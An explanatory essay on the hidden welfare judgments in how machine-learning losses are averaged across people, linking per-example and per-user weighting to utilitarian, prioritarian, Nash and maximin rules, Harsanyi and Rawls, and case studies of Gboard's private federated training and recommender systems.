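# Hidden welfare judgments in how losses are averaged across people

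## How an average of losses ranks outcomes for people

A machine-learning model learns from examples. A phone keyboard, for instance, learns to suggest the next word from sentences people have typed. For each example, a formula called the loss function compares the model's output with the right answer and returns a number, the loss, which is higher the worse the output was. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the average loss over all the examples. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) compare this procedure with an older one from economics, in which a planner distributes a good to maximize a weighted sum of people's well-being.

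When the examples come from many people, one model serves them all, and past a certain point a change that lowers one person's loss raises another's. Any average determines how large a fall in one person's loss offsets a given rise in another's. Economists and philosophers express such trade-offs in a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the well-being of everyone affected, and they have long disagreed about which rule is right. An engineer who averages losses also ranks outcomes for people, usually without intending to. The comparison with economics assumes that a lower loss means greater well-being, which some critics dispute.

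### Weights and curves

Write Lᵢ for the average loss over the examples that person i supplied. A trainer who wants a single number to minimise can use

F = a₁φ(L₁) + a₂φ(L₂) + … + aₙφ(Lₙ)

where the a's are weights that sum to one and φ is a curve that bends each person's loss before the adding.

Each person's weight depends on the unit of averaging, that is, whether each example, each user or each group gets an equal share. Under per-example averaging, a person who supplied 90 of 100 examples has a weight of 0.9. Under per-user averaging, the trainer averages first within each person and then across people, so each of n people has a weight of 1/n.

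The curve separately determines whether a given increase in loss counts as worse when it falls on someone whose loss is already high. A straight line, φ(L) = L, gives equal increases the same weight. With φ(L) = L², going from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.15 to the person's term, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Many loss functions are also curved. Squared error, for example, penalises one large miss more than two misses half the size, but that curve applies to single examples, while φ applies to a person's overall loss. Someone who says they have "just taken the average" has usually chosen the example as the unit and the straight line as the curve.

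A small case shows how much this matters. Three users supply 90, 9 and 1 examples, and the trainer can choose among three models.

| Model | Loss of user 1 (90 examples) | Loss of user 2 (9 examples) | Loss of user 3 (1 example) | Per-example average | Per-user average | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.152** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.295 | **0.4** | 0.7 |
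| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

Model A's per-example average loss is (90 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.152, the lowest of the three and about half of B's, even though users 2 and 3 both do worse under A than under B or C. Per-user averaging favours B, and a trainer who looks only at the worst-served user will choose C. No model is best for every user, so more careful measurement cannot settle the choice.

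Raising the losses to a power before averaging can change the ranking, but how much depends on the weights. If each user has equal weight, B still ranks first when the losses are squared, and C narrowly leads when they are cubed (the cubes sum to 0.375 for C and 0.378 for B). If each example has equal weight, A still ranks first after cubing, B overtakes it at the fourth power, and C does not lead until the fourteenth. A trainer may therefore penalize high losses steeply with little effect, because averaging over examples has already reduced the weight of the person with the high loss to one hundredth.

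### Four rules and the family that joins them

Welfare economists usually work with well-being, or utility, where higher is better. If each user's utility u is 1 minus their loss, the utilities are (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) under model A, (0.7, 0.8, 0.3) under B and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) under C. Four rules for combining such numbers are common in the literature.

| Rule | Quantity to maximise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
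| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 1.5 | **1.8** | 1.5 |
| Prioritarian | g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), here with g(u) = √u | 2.03 | **2.28** | 2.12 |
| Nash welfare | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | 0.072 | **0.168** | 0.125 |
| Maximin | the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.5** |

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, regardless of who receives it. Dividing the sum by the number of people doesn't change the ranking as long as that number stays fixed. A prioritarian also adds, but first applies a function g that rises and flattens out, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Nash welfare, named after John Nash for his work on bargaining, multiplies utilities, so doubling one person's utility exactly makes up for halving another's. Maximin ranks outcomes by the worst-off person alone. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020)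 prefer a refinement of maximin for ties and near-ties, which raises the worst-off as far as possible, then the second worst-off without lowering the first, and so on up.

These rules are closer relatives than the table suggests. Engineers who share out network capacity use a family of functions under the name alpha-fairness, which Chen and Hooker write as

W = [u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)] / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 other than 1

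and as log u₁ + … + log uₙ when α equals 1. At α = 0 it is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes exactly as Nash welfare does, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit it approaches maximin, and every positive value in between is a prioritarian rule of some strength.

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson used the same family to build an index of inequality, with incomes in place of utilities. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. The further this figure falls below the mean, the worse the inequality. For model B with α = 2, the equivalent equal utility is 0.499. B's mean utility is 0.6, so a person who holds that value of α would give up about 17 per cent of the total to have the rest spread evenly. Model C gives everybody 0.5, so it ranks just above B at α = 2, although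 it ranks below B at α = 1.

Practitioners have little basis for choosing α because, as Chen and Hooker complain, the number has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula. A mixture of the mean and the minimum is easier to interpret. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, write it as (1 − ρ) × mean + ρ × minimum and show that it is a special case of a more general rule. That rule takes a set of permissible weightings of people, scores each outcome by the permissible weighting that makes it look worst, and chooses the outcome with the best score. The rule is utilitarian if the set contains only equal weights, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting, because the least favourable one then puts all the weight on the worst-off person. For the three users, the mixture ranks C above B when ρ is greater than one third.

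Echenique and colleagues focus on letting ρ depend on how well off the whole society is. Suppose a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients have chances of 0.2 and 0.4 without it. Giving it to the stronger patient yields chances of 0.2 and 0.8, which have the higher sum. Giving it to the weaker patient yields 0.4 and 0.4, which have the higher minimum. In a pandemic, hospitals' crisis guidelines lean toward the higher sum, while ordinary standards of care give relatively more priority to the worst-off. On this view, the choice between sum and minimum can vary with circumstances.

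### The slope is the welfare weight

If person i's well-being rises by a tiny amount d, total welfare rises by d times the slope of the rule with respect to that person's well-being. This slope is the person's welfare weight, which measures how much a small gain to them counts relative to the same gain to someone else. For a sum of the form a₁g(u₁) + … + aₙg(uₙ), the weight is aᵢ times g′(uᵢ), the steepness of the curve g at uᵢ. The unit of averaging determines aᵢ, and the curve determines g′(uᵢ).

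In the alpha family with equal shares, the weight is 1/u^α. Chen and Hooker point out that if person i is worse off than person j, a one-unit gain to i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units to j. The weights at model A, scaled so that user 1 has a weight of 1 in every case except maximin, are as follows.

| Rule | User 1 (u = 0.9) | User 2 (u = 0.4) | User 3 (u = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example averaging, no curve | 1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
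| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 1 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | all the weight |

The top row runs in the opposite direction from the others. Economists commonly expect a welfare function to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton condition, which requires that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one raise total welfare, or at least not lower it. Per-example averaging fails this condition here, since a transfer of 0.1 from user 1 to user 3 would raise the average loss by 0.089. It fails because user 1 has the lowest loss and also supplies the most data, not because the method favours the well-off as such. We would expect this combination often, since a model tends to fit best what it has seen most.

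Training uses these weights directly. The usual method, gradient descent, improves a model in small steps. At each step it works out, for each person, the change in the parameters that would lower that person's loss fastest. It multiplies each person's change by aᵢφ′(Lᵢ) and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum. If examples have equal shares and losses are squared, the multipliers at model A are in the proportion 90 × 0.1 to 9 × 0.6 to 1 × 0.8, or 9 to 5.4 to 0.8. Squaring narrows the gap between users 1 and 3 from 90-fold to about 11-fold, but the best-served user still has the largest multiplier. The multipliers change as losses change during training, unless φ is a straight line. Under a worst-case rule, all the weight moves to a new person whenever that person becomes the worst-served.

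### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Bentham and Mill more or less took adding up welfare across people for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starting from choices under risk. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sets out a version of his argument with three premises.

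1. The ranking of risky prospects as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so that one can give each outcome a number and rank a prospect by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each individual obeys the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.

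It follows that overall goodness is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the moral scale, coconuts for both has value 0 and bananas for both has value 1. An apple has utility a for Ann, meaning that it is exactly as good for her as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. A strawberry has utility s for Bob in the same sense. Let w be the moral value of Ann having a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the value of the reverse. The aim is to find x, the moral value of Ann having an apple and Bob a strawberry.

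If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's outcome varies, so by the third premise the moral ranking must match hers. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth a × w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth s × v. Now consider two arrangements that depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both arrangements, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by the third premise the arrangements are equally good. The first is worth half of x and the second is worth half of aw + sv. Hence x = aw + sv, which is a weighted sum.

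A critic can also object to the step involving the coin toss. The first arrangement treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands, while the second always leaves one of them with the fruit and the other with the coconut. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first, and so, as Greaves points out, has a principled reason to reject the third premise.

The theorem falls short of utilitarianism in two ways, which correspond to the two choices in an average of losses. First, the proof does not fix the weights w and v, and Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established only a weighted utilitarianism. Shares of 90, 9 and 1 are compatible with all three premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close this gap with impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Per-example averaging violates this principle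 if losses stand for well-being. Swapping the losses of users 1 and 3 under model A raises the average from 0.152 to 0.775, even though the same three losses occur.

The other gap is that the theorem's utilities come from comparisons between gambles and need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, then five units each for two people beats ten for one and none for the other, and ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities is prioritarian. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs a further premise, that utility is a linear function of well-being. They add that even without it, anyone who accepts the other premises and thinks it right to be cautious when gambling with one person's well-being must give priority to the worse-off when distributing well-being among several people. Greaves calls Sen's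 objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". On Greaves's account, how people talked about well-being before decision theory left open how large one gain was compared with another, so Harsanyi was free to settle it using gambles.

Harsanyi's second argument imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which under equal chances is the plain average over people. The average over users is the loss expected by an observer who is equally likely to be any of the three users. This observer expects a loss of 0.4 from model B and 0.5 from the others, and so chooses B. The average over examples is the loss expected by an observer who is equally likely to be the user for any of the hundred examples, which is 0.152 for model A.

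Harsanyi's results are still the standard justification for averaging. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), a paper on tuning language models to people's preferences, takes the population's average utility as its target and cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify this.

### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls also reasoned from ignorance about one's own place but reached a different rule. His book *A Theory of Justice* rejects the utilitarian trade-off at the outset, because justice does not allow larger advantages for many to outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. Its main device is the original position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a fair and impartial point of view. In this position, free and equal people must jointly agree on principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides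 their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances.

In Chen and Hooker's summary of the argument for maximin, the parties must adopt a policy that each can rationally accept on learning who they are. Rawls held that no rational person will accept a policy that leaves them worst-off unless they would have been even worse off under every other policy. A fair arrangement therefore makes the position of the worst-off as good as it can be. Besides the veil of ignorance, the argument depends mainly on this standard of acceptance. Rawls's parties ask whether the person who ends up worst-off could still accept the policy, while Harsanyi's observer asks which policy is best on average, given an equal chance of being anyone.

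Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, arguing that the principle leads to absurd decisions and that people in the original position would do better to maximise expected utility. Maximin looks bad, for example, if we add a model D with losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.51 for users 1, 2 and 3. It still favours C over D, even though choosing C raises the losses of users 1 and 2 by 0.49 each and lowers user 3's loss by only 0.01.

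This counts against maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, but Rawls denied relying on any such rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls that rule and the maximin criterion of equity "two very different things" and says the reasons for the criterion should stand independently of the rule. Model D is also awkward for the criterion if that criterion is applied to every small decision, but Rawls applied it to the design of social institutions and the distribution of "primary goods", the things every rational person wants to have. Chen and Hooker think it can plausibly extend to distribution in general, especially in combination with some concern for efficiency. A trainer who cites Rawls for minimising the highest loss is using his formula, but would need an extension of that sort to rely on his argument as well.

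### Comparing one person with another

Each rule relies on certain comparisons between people making sense, but not all rules rely on the same ones. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of differences from comparisons of levels. Deciding which friend would gain the most from a spare concert ticket requires comparing differences, while deciding which friend is worst off requires comparing levels.

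Utilitarians need only the first kind. If we add 0.3 to user 1's loss under every model because this user starts from a worse position, the per-user averages all rise by 0.1 and B still ranks first. Maximin needs only the second kind. The same adjustment changes the highest losses to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, which moves its choice from C to B. Prioritarians need both, since their rule depends on how badly off people are and on how much they gain.

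Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, doesn't require a common unit. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the ranking doesn't change. It does require a zero point for each person, which in bargaining theory is what that person would have if the talks broke down. Chen and Hooker object that an unfair starting point can produce an unfair result, and that the axiom that makes the unit irrelevant arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge fairness.

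In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of utility between people have any meaning. His view was influential, and many economists still avoid such comparisons. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them, arguing that economists cannot address equality and distribution without them. Harsanyi holds that people make these comparisons constantly and sometimes get them wrong, especially across cultures, but that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful.

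The doubt is hard to dismiss because an analyst cannot infer the unit from people's choices. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two groups of equal size and two options, a and b, where b has utility 0 for everyone. In the first group, 90 per cent of people have utility 1 for option a and the rest have −1. In the second group, 30 per cent have 1 and 70 per cent have −1. The group averages for a are 0.8 and −0.4, so a is better in total. If people in the second group feel everything three times as strongly, their average becomes −1.2, and b is better. Everyone would make the same choices in both cases, so an analyst could not use records of those choices to work out which case is the true one.

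A loss function does not remove this trouble, because it scores everyone on one scale only by stipulation. For the same three users, multiplying user 1's losses by 90 and user 2's by 9, then adding up all three users' losses with equal shares, gives the same ranking as per-example averaging, A before B before C. The sum is the same whether the factor of 90 means that user 1 matters ninety times as much as user 3, or that all three matter equally and user 1, who types ninety times as much as user 3, meets the model's errors ninety times as often.

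## Phone keyboards and recommenders: counting examples or counting users

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns from what people type, and some people type far more than others. Whoever trains it determines, deliberately or not, how much a heavy typist counts. Google's engineers have published several accounts of how they train its Gboard phone keyboard. Between 2019 and 2023, they switched from counting examples to counting devices for privacy reasons.

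### Federated averaging

Federated learning trains one shared model without collecting people's raw data. The data stay on each client, here a phone, and only changes to the model travel to the company's server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. It runs in rounds:

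1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client splits its own examples into batches and adjusts the model by gradient descent after each batch, going through its data once or several times.
3. Each client sends back its adjusted model.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving client k the weight nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of examples on that client and n is the total. The result is the starting model for the next round.

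The weight comes from bookkeeping. McMahan and colleagues start from the ordinary average loss over all n examples and regroup the sum by client:

f(w) = (n₁/n) F₁(w) + … + (n_K/n) F_K(w)

Here w stands for the model's parameters and Fₖ for the average loss on client k. If every client takes a single step using all its data, the server's average equals one step of gradient descent on f. This is per-example averaging, so for the three users with 90, 9 and 1 examples the trainer ends up with model A, which serves the heavy typist best. The paper lists as a defining property of the setting that some users "will make much heavier use" of an app than others. It treats this as a difficulty for the optimisation and does not discuss who gains from it.

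Clients usually take more than one step, so the amount of data a user has affects both how far the user's copy of the model moves and how much weight the server gives it. With batches of one example and a single pass, user 1's phone takes 90 steps and user 3's phone takes one. If all steps had the same length and direction, user 1's copy would move 90 times as far and get 90 times the weight, giving user 1 8,100 times as much influence as user 3. Real ratios are smaller because steps shrink as the model comes to fit the local data. Even a server that gives every client equal weight does not quite achieve per-user averaging, because heavy typists' phones take more steps and still send back larger changes.

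In *Federated Automatic Differentiation*, Rush, Charles and Garrett (2024) offer this as the reason weighting by examples makes faster progress early in training. They gave each client the weight nₖ^q, so that q = 1 counts examples and q = 0 counts clients, and let the system adjust q during training. On five standard benchmarks, adjusting q did no better or worse than counting examples, and varying a fixed q made little difference. In one of the five, every client had the same amount of data, so clients were weighted equally whatever the value of q. On an artificial task with very unequal clients, counting examples did much better at first, but counting clients did better by the end. These results concern overall loss and accuracy, and two weightings can have the same average accuracy and still favour different people, so the benchmarks do not show that the choice is harmless to light users.

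### A cap introduced for privacy

A keyboard model can memorise its training data, including passwords and private messages. Differential privacy limits this by requiring the trained model to be nearly the same whether or not a given piece of data was in the training set. Formally, for any set of possible results, the probability of getting a result in that set with the data present must be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small constant δ.

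Most earlier work took the "piece of data" to be one example. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, argued that this protects too little, because one user may contribute many thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. They required the privacy guarantee to hold when someone adds or removes a user's entire history. This requirement also limits how much any one user can influence the model, however much they type.

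Their version of federated averaging enforces it with three devices. The first is a cap on weights. User k gets

wₖ = min(nₖ/ŵ, 1)

so weight grows with the amount of data until the user has ŵ examples, and then stops. The second, clipping, shortens any user's update (the change their data would make to the model) to a maximum length S. The third is random noise, which the server adds to the average to hide whatever influence remains.

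The engineer can move between the two units of averaging by changing ŵ. For the three users, the results are as follows.

| Cap ŵ | Weights of users 1, 2 and 3 | Shares of the total | Average loss, model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1, 0.1, 0.011 | 90%, 9%, 1% | **0.152** | 0.295 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.36 | **0.275** | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% each | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.5 |

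A cap of 90 leaves every user's weight unchanged, which gives per-example averaging, while a cap of 1 gives everyone the same weight, which is per-user averaging. The choice switches from model A to model B when ŵ falls below 18.5. Caps between 1 and 90 reduce the influence of only the heaviest typists, so at ŵ = 10, user 2 still counts nine times as much as user 3. The cap does not depend on how well the model serves anyone, so no value of ŵ leads to model C, and the cap is not a form of priority for the badly off.

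Privacy gives the engineer another reason to weight users equally. The noise has to be large enough to hide one user's greatest possible effect on the average, and that effect is proportional to S divided by the sum of everyone's weights. Lowering ŵ raises this sum, in the example from 1.11 at ŵ = 90 to 3 at ŵ = 1, so the same guarantee needs only 37 per cent as much noise. Someone who wanted only an accurate private model would therefore have a reason to count users equally, and Rush and colleagues note that private averages often leave out weights for this kind of reason.

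McMahan and colleagues did not test how the cap affects different users. They prepared their Reddit data so that each of 763,430 authors had exactly 1,600 tokens (words or similar units), which gave everyone a weight of 1. The private model predicted the next word correctly 17.5 per cent of the time, against 17.6 per cent for the ordinary one, but needed about sixty times as much computation. Its privacy guarantee had an ε of 4.6, which means that one author's presence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 100.

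### Gboard's weights in practice

Google trained its early keyboard models by weighting each phone by its number of examples. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) describes training a next-word model for US English with the weight nₖ/N, where nₖ is the number of examples on phone k and N is the total number of examples. Over 3,000 rounds, 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences, or about 400 per phone. A phone that processed 4,000 sentences in a round had ten times the weight of one that processed 400.

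By 2023 the formula had changed. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty models that Google had deployed. In its algorithm, the server adds up the clipped updates, adds noise and divides by the number of devices, with no term for how much anyone typed. By then, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had privacy guarantees. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from June of that year, says that Google requires differential privacy for all new training of the keyboard's language models on users' phones.

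So each device now has an equal share in a round, but people's shares still differ. Someone with two phones counts twice. A phone takes part only when it is charging and on an unmetered network, and its owner can switch the feature off, so some people who use the keyboard have no weight in training on users' data. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues warned that a phone's availability could correlate with its user's dialect, since speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours. Gboard now trains separate models by language and country, which removes that problem.

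A phone's influence on the model also depends on how often it takes part in training. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a minimum delay before a phone may check in again, partly to avoid over- or under-representing individual devices. Xu and colleagues used timers of two to six days, because the privacy guarantee is stronger when each device takes part less often. One US English model was trained for 2,800 rounds of at least 6,500 devices, which makes at least 18 million participations, or about 1.4 per device on average in an estimated population of 13 million. But some device could take part seven times, and over the whole of training it could have seven times the influence of one that took part once.

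The published tests do not show who gained from the change, because they report averages over all users and do not separate light typists from heavy ones. Xu and colleagues compared each private model with its predecessor on live users. Where the predecessor was a simple table of word frequencies, people picked the keyboard's suggestions 3 to 8 per cent more often. Where it was a neural network without privacy, the pick rate rose or fell by less than half a per cent. The pick rate is a proportion of predictions. If Google pools predictions from all users to calculate it, the test counts examples even though the training counts devices.

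### Clipping and unusual vocabularies

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because clipping shortens only the updates that exceed a maximum length. An update may be long because the person has a lot of data and their phone takes many training steps, in which case clipping limits the influence of heavy typists, as the cap does. It may also be long because the current model predicts the person's writing badly, and then clipping limits the influence of someone the model already serves poorly. Xu and colleagues' method for choosing the maximum aims for the median update length, so it would shorten about half of all updates, without distinguishing between these two reasons.

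Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on a keyboard-like task. They took 80,000 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each and trained next-word models by federated averaging, with and without clipping and noise, giving all participants equal weight. The private models had an overall accuracy of just over 18 per cent, about the same as the ordinary model's 18.3. They then grouped the users by vocabulary size. The private model was worse than the ordinary one for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, about equal for people with large vocabularies, and much better for people with extremely small ones.

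This is weaker evidence than the paper's introduction suggests. There, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that accuracy falls disproportionately for "users with bigger vocabularies". The gain for users with the smallest vocabularies is partly an artefact. Many of them posted mostly emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single marker for unknown words, and a model that favours very common items easily guesses it. Still, their explanation for the loss among users with mid-sized vocabularies is plausible. Early in training, the model predicts only the most common words. People who write simply then produce small updates that point in similar directions, which are not clipped and still have an effect despite the noise, while the larger updates from people who write in more complex ways lose most of their effect.

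The effect is clearer in an experiment with handwritten digits, where each image is its own unit and typing habits play no part. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone.

| Training method | Accuracy on the rare digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

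Accuracy on the digit 2, which was not rare, fell only from 99 to 98 per cent. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient (the direction and size of the change to the model) for the 8s still had length 110 at the end of training, while that for the common digits had dropped to 11. Shortening both to the maximum length of 1 divides the first by 110 and the second by 11. A prioritarian rule gives people more weight as their losses rise, and here the procedure did the opposite. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the usual remedies of repeating or overweighting the rare examples cannot simply be added to private training, because the privacy guarantee depends on limiting how much any one example can affect the model.

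It is uncertain how much of this applies to Gboard. McMahan and colleagues looked for a similar bias in 2017 by counting how many of a model's top ten predictions were among the most common words, and found little difference between private and ordinary models of similar quality. Google's later system also starts from a model trained on public web text, so it can predict more than the most common words from the start. Larger batches narrowed the gap in the digit experiment, and Gboard's rounds have at least 6,500 devices, compared with 100 in the Reddit experiment. But Xu and colleagues increase the noise in proportion to the number of devices, so the larger rounds strengthen privacy without making the average less noisy. Comparing the deployed models' accuracy by vocabulary or dialect would answer the question, but the published papers include no such comparison.

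### Activity weights in recommenders

Recommender systems, which choose videos, products or places to show people, have the same imbalance, and some of their designers correct for it to improve results rather than to protect privacy. At YouTube, Covington and Adams (2016) generated a fixed number of training examples for each user. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* describes this as "effectively weighting our users equally in the loss function" and says that it improved results with live users.

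A recent case gives results by user group. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2027), in *InitGen*, describe a model that suggests things to ask when someone opens the assistant on an OPPO phone. The assistant has over 150 million monthly users, and the most active supply a disproportionate share of the training data. The researchers sorted users into groups by activity and gave every record from a group the weight

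w = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5

with click rates in percentage points. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a group with the average click rate has a weight of 1, and no weight falls below 0.5 or exceeds 1.5. This is a mild correction. A group that clicks on 2.01 per cent of suggestions, when the average is 1.06, gets a weight of 0.78, and one that clicks on 0.78 per cent gets 1.07. The formula also uses click rates and not amounts of data. Someone with a hundred times as many records as another person still has far more influence.

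In a randomised test on live users, the weight had the following effect.

| Users | Click rate without the weight | Click rate with it | Extra clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical click rate above average | 2.01% | 2.03% | 138 |
| Historical click rate below average | 0.78% | 0.85% | 1,030 |
| All | 1.06% | 1.12% | 1,168 |

People who rarely clicked accounted for 88 per cent of the extra clicks. The change for frequent clickers is too small to distinguish from chance, even if we treat each of the roughly 480,000 suggestions shown to them in each arm as independent. So one group gained on average without a measurable average loss to the other. The earlier example with three models assumed that one user's gain is another's loss, but this test suggests that a system can have room to help some users before it has to make others worse off. Perhaps the model had little left to learn from more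 records of frequent clickers. Clicks are a rough measure of benefit, though, and a group average can hide individual losses.

Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, instead give more weight to some of the most active people. They took three public datasets, of visits to places from Gowalla, business reviews from Yelp and book reviews from Amazon, and grouped the users in each by how active they were and how popular their choices were. Active users with unusual tastes made up about a quarter of the users and 38 to 45 per cent of the data. Adding this group's data to a training set improved recommendations, averaged across all users, more than adding any other group's data did.

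Liu and colleagues' method multiplies a user's weight by d^α, where d is the number of items the user has interacted with. The exponent works like q above: 0 counts users equally and 1 counts them in proportion to their activity. A second factor gives more weight to unpopular items. Compared with equal weights for users and items, the tuned method found on average 20 per cent more of the items that people went on to choose with a simple model, and 1.2 per cent more with a stronger one. Much of the gain comes from weighting items. On Gowalla, with the simple model, the tuned method gave the same results as a version that weights items but counts users equally. Weighting users by activity helped most clearly with the stronger model on Yelp, where it raised the score from 0.0630 to 0.0641. The method also reduces the weight of inactive users, and the paper does not report results for them separately.

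The same experiments also compare counting users equally in training with counting activity, with no weight on items. Both methods were scored by an average over users in which each person counted once. Counting users equally did better on Gowalla (0.1805 against 0.1766 with the stronger model), but counting activity did better on Amazon's books (0.0044 against 0.0039 with the simple model). A designer who cares about each user equally may therefore do better to train with unequal weights, if active users' data help the model serve the rest. This means one can't safely infer a designer's aim from the training weights.

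Equal weights can also leave people unequally served. In *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Li (2023) points out that the average can be high even when people with unusual tastes get poor results, as long as the majority get excellent ones.

 

Li writes, "Equal treatment of users when training does not result in equal quality when recommending." Li's remedy gives more weight to people whose tastes are far from the mainstream, and Li found that the accuracy of a person's recommendations indicated this distance better than other measures did. Making the weight rise as accuracy falls goes beyond choosing a unit, because it bends the curve φ and so gives priority to the badly served.

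### Which unit is the utilitarian one

A utilitarian adds up well-being, so whether to count examples or users depends on what a person's well-being from the product consists of. Suppose that each use of the keyboard is a separate small benefit, worth 1 minus the loss on that use. User i's well-being is then nᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), and the sum over the three users is 84.8 under model A, 70.5 under B and 50 under C. Minimising the per-example average loss maximises this sum, so on this assumption per-example averaging is ordinary utilitarianism.

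It also avoids the objection of partiality that arises when losses are used to measure well-being. If user i's well-being is nᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), then under model A user 1 has 81 units and user 3 has 0.2, and swapping those amounts would not change the total.

Now suppose a person's well-being depends on how good the keyboard is on average, however much they use it. Well-being is then 1 − Lᵢ, and the utilitarian counts users equally and chooses B. This fits cases where quality determines whether people can rely on a tool at all, or whether it recognises the way they write. For next-word suggestions, where the benefit is mostly a few saved keystrokes, the first reading seems more natural. The main reason to doubt it is that benefits may not grow in proportion to use.

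If the benefit grows more slowly than use, the exponent q in nₖ^q can be interpreted as a fact about how much more a person gains from a better model when they type more. For the three users, a utilitarian prefers A when q is above about 0.35 and B when it is below. The privacy cap corresponds to the odder assumption that each use is worth the same up to the ŵth and that later uses are worth nothing. Someone who types with difficulty may also gain more from each correct suggestion than a fast typist, and neither counting examples nor counting users includes this difference.

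Per-example averaging can also mislead because people use a product less when it serves them badly. Suppose that user 2, who has a loss of 0.6 under model A, tires of bad suggestions and uses the product 3 times instead of 9. Total benefit falls from 84.8 to 82.4, but the per-example average loss also falls, from 0.152 to 0.123, so the model appears to have improved. The average matches the utilitarian sum only while the number of uses is fixed. Li raises a similar concern about recommenders, where people with unusual tastes may give up on the system, leaving it even less data about people like them. Per-user averaging reduces the problem, since user 2 keeps full weight as long as any of their data remain, but it too omits people who leave altogether.

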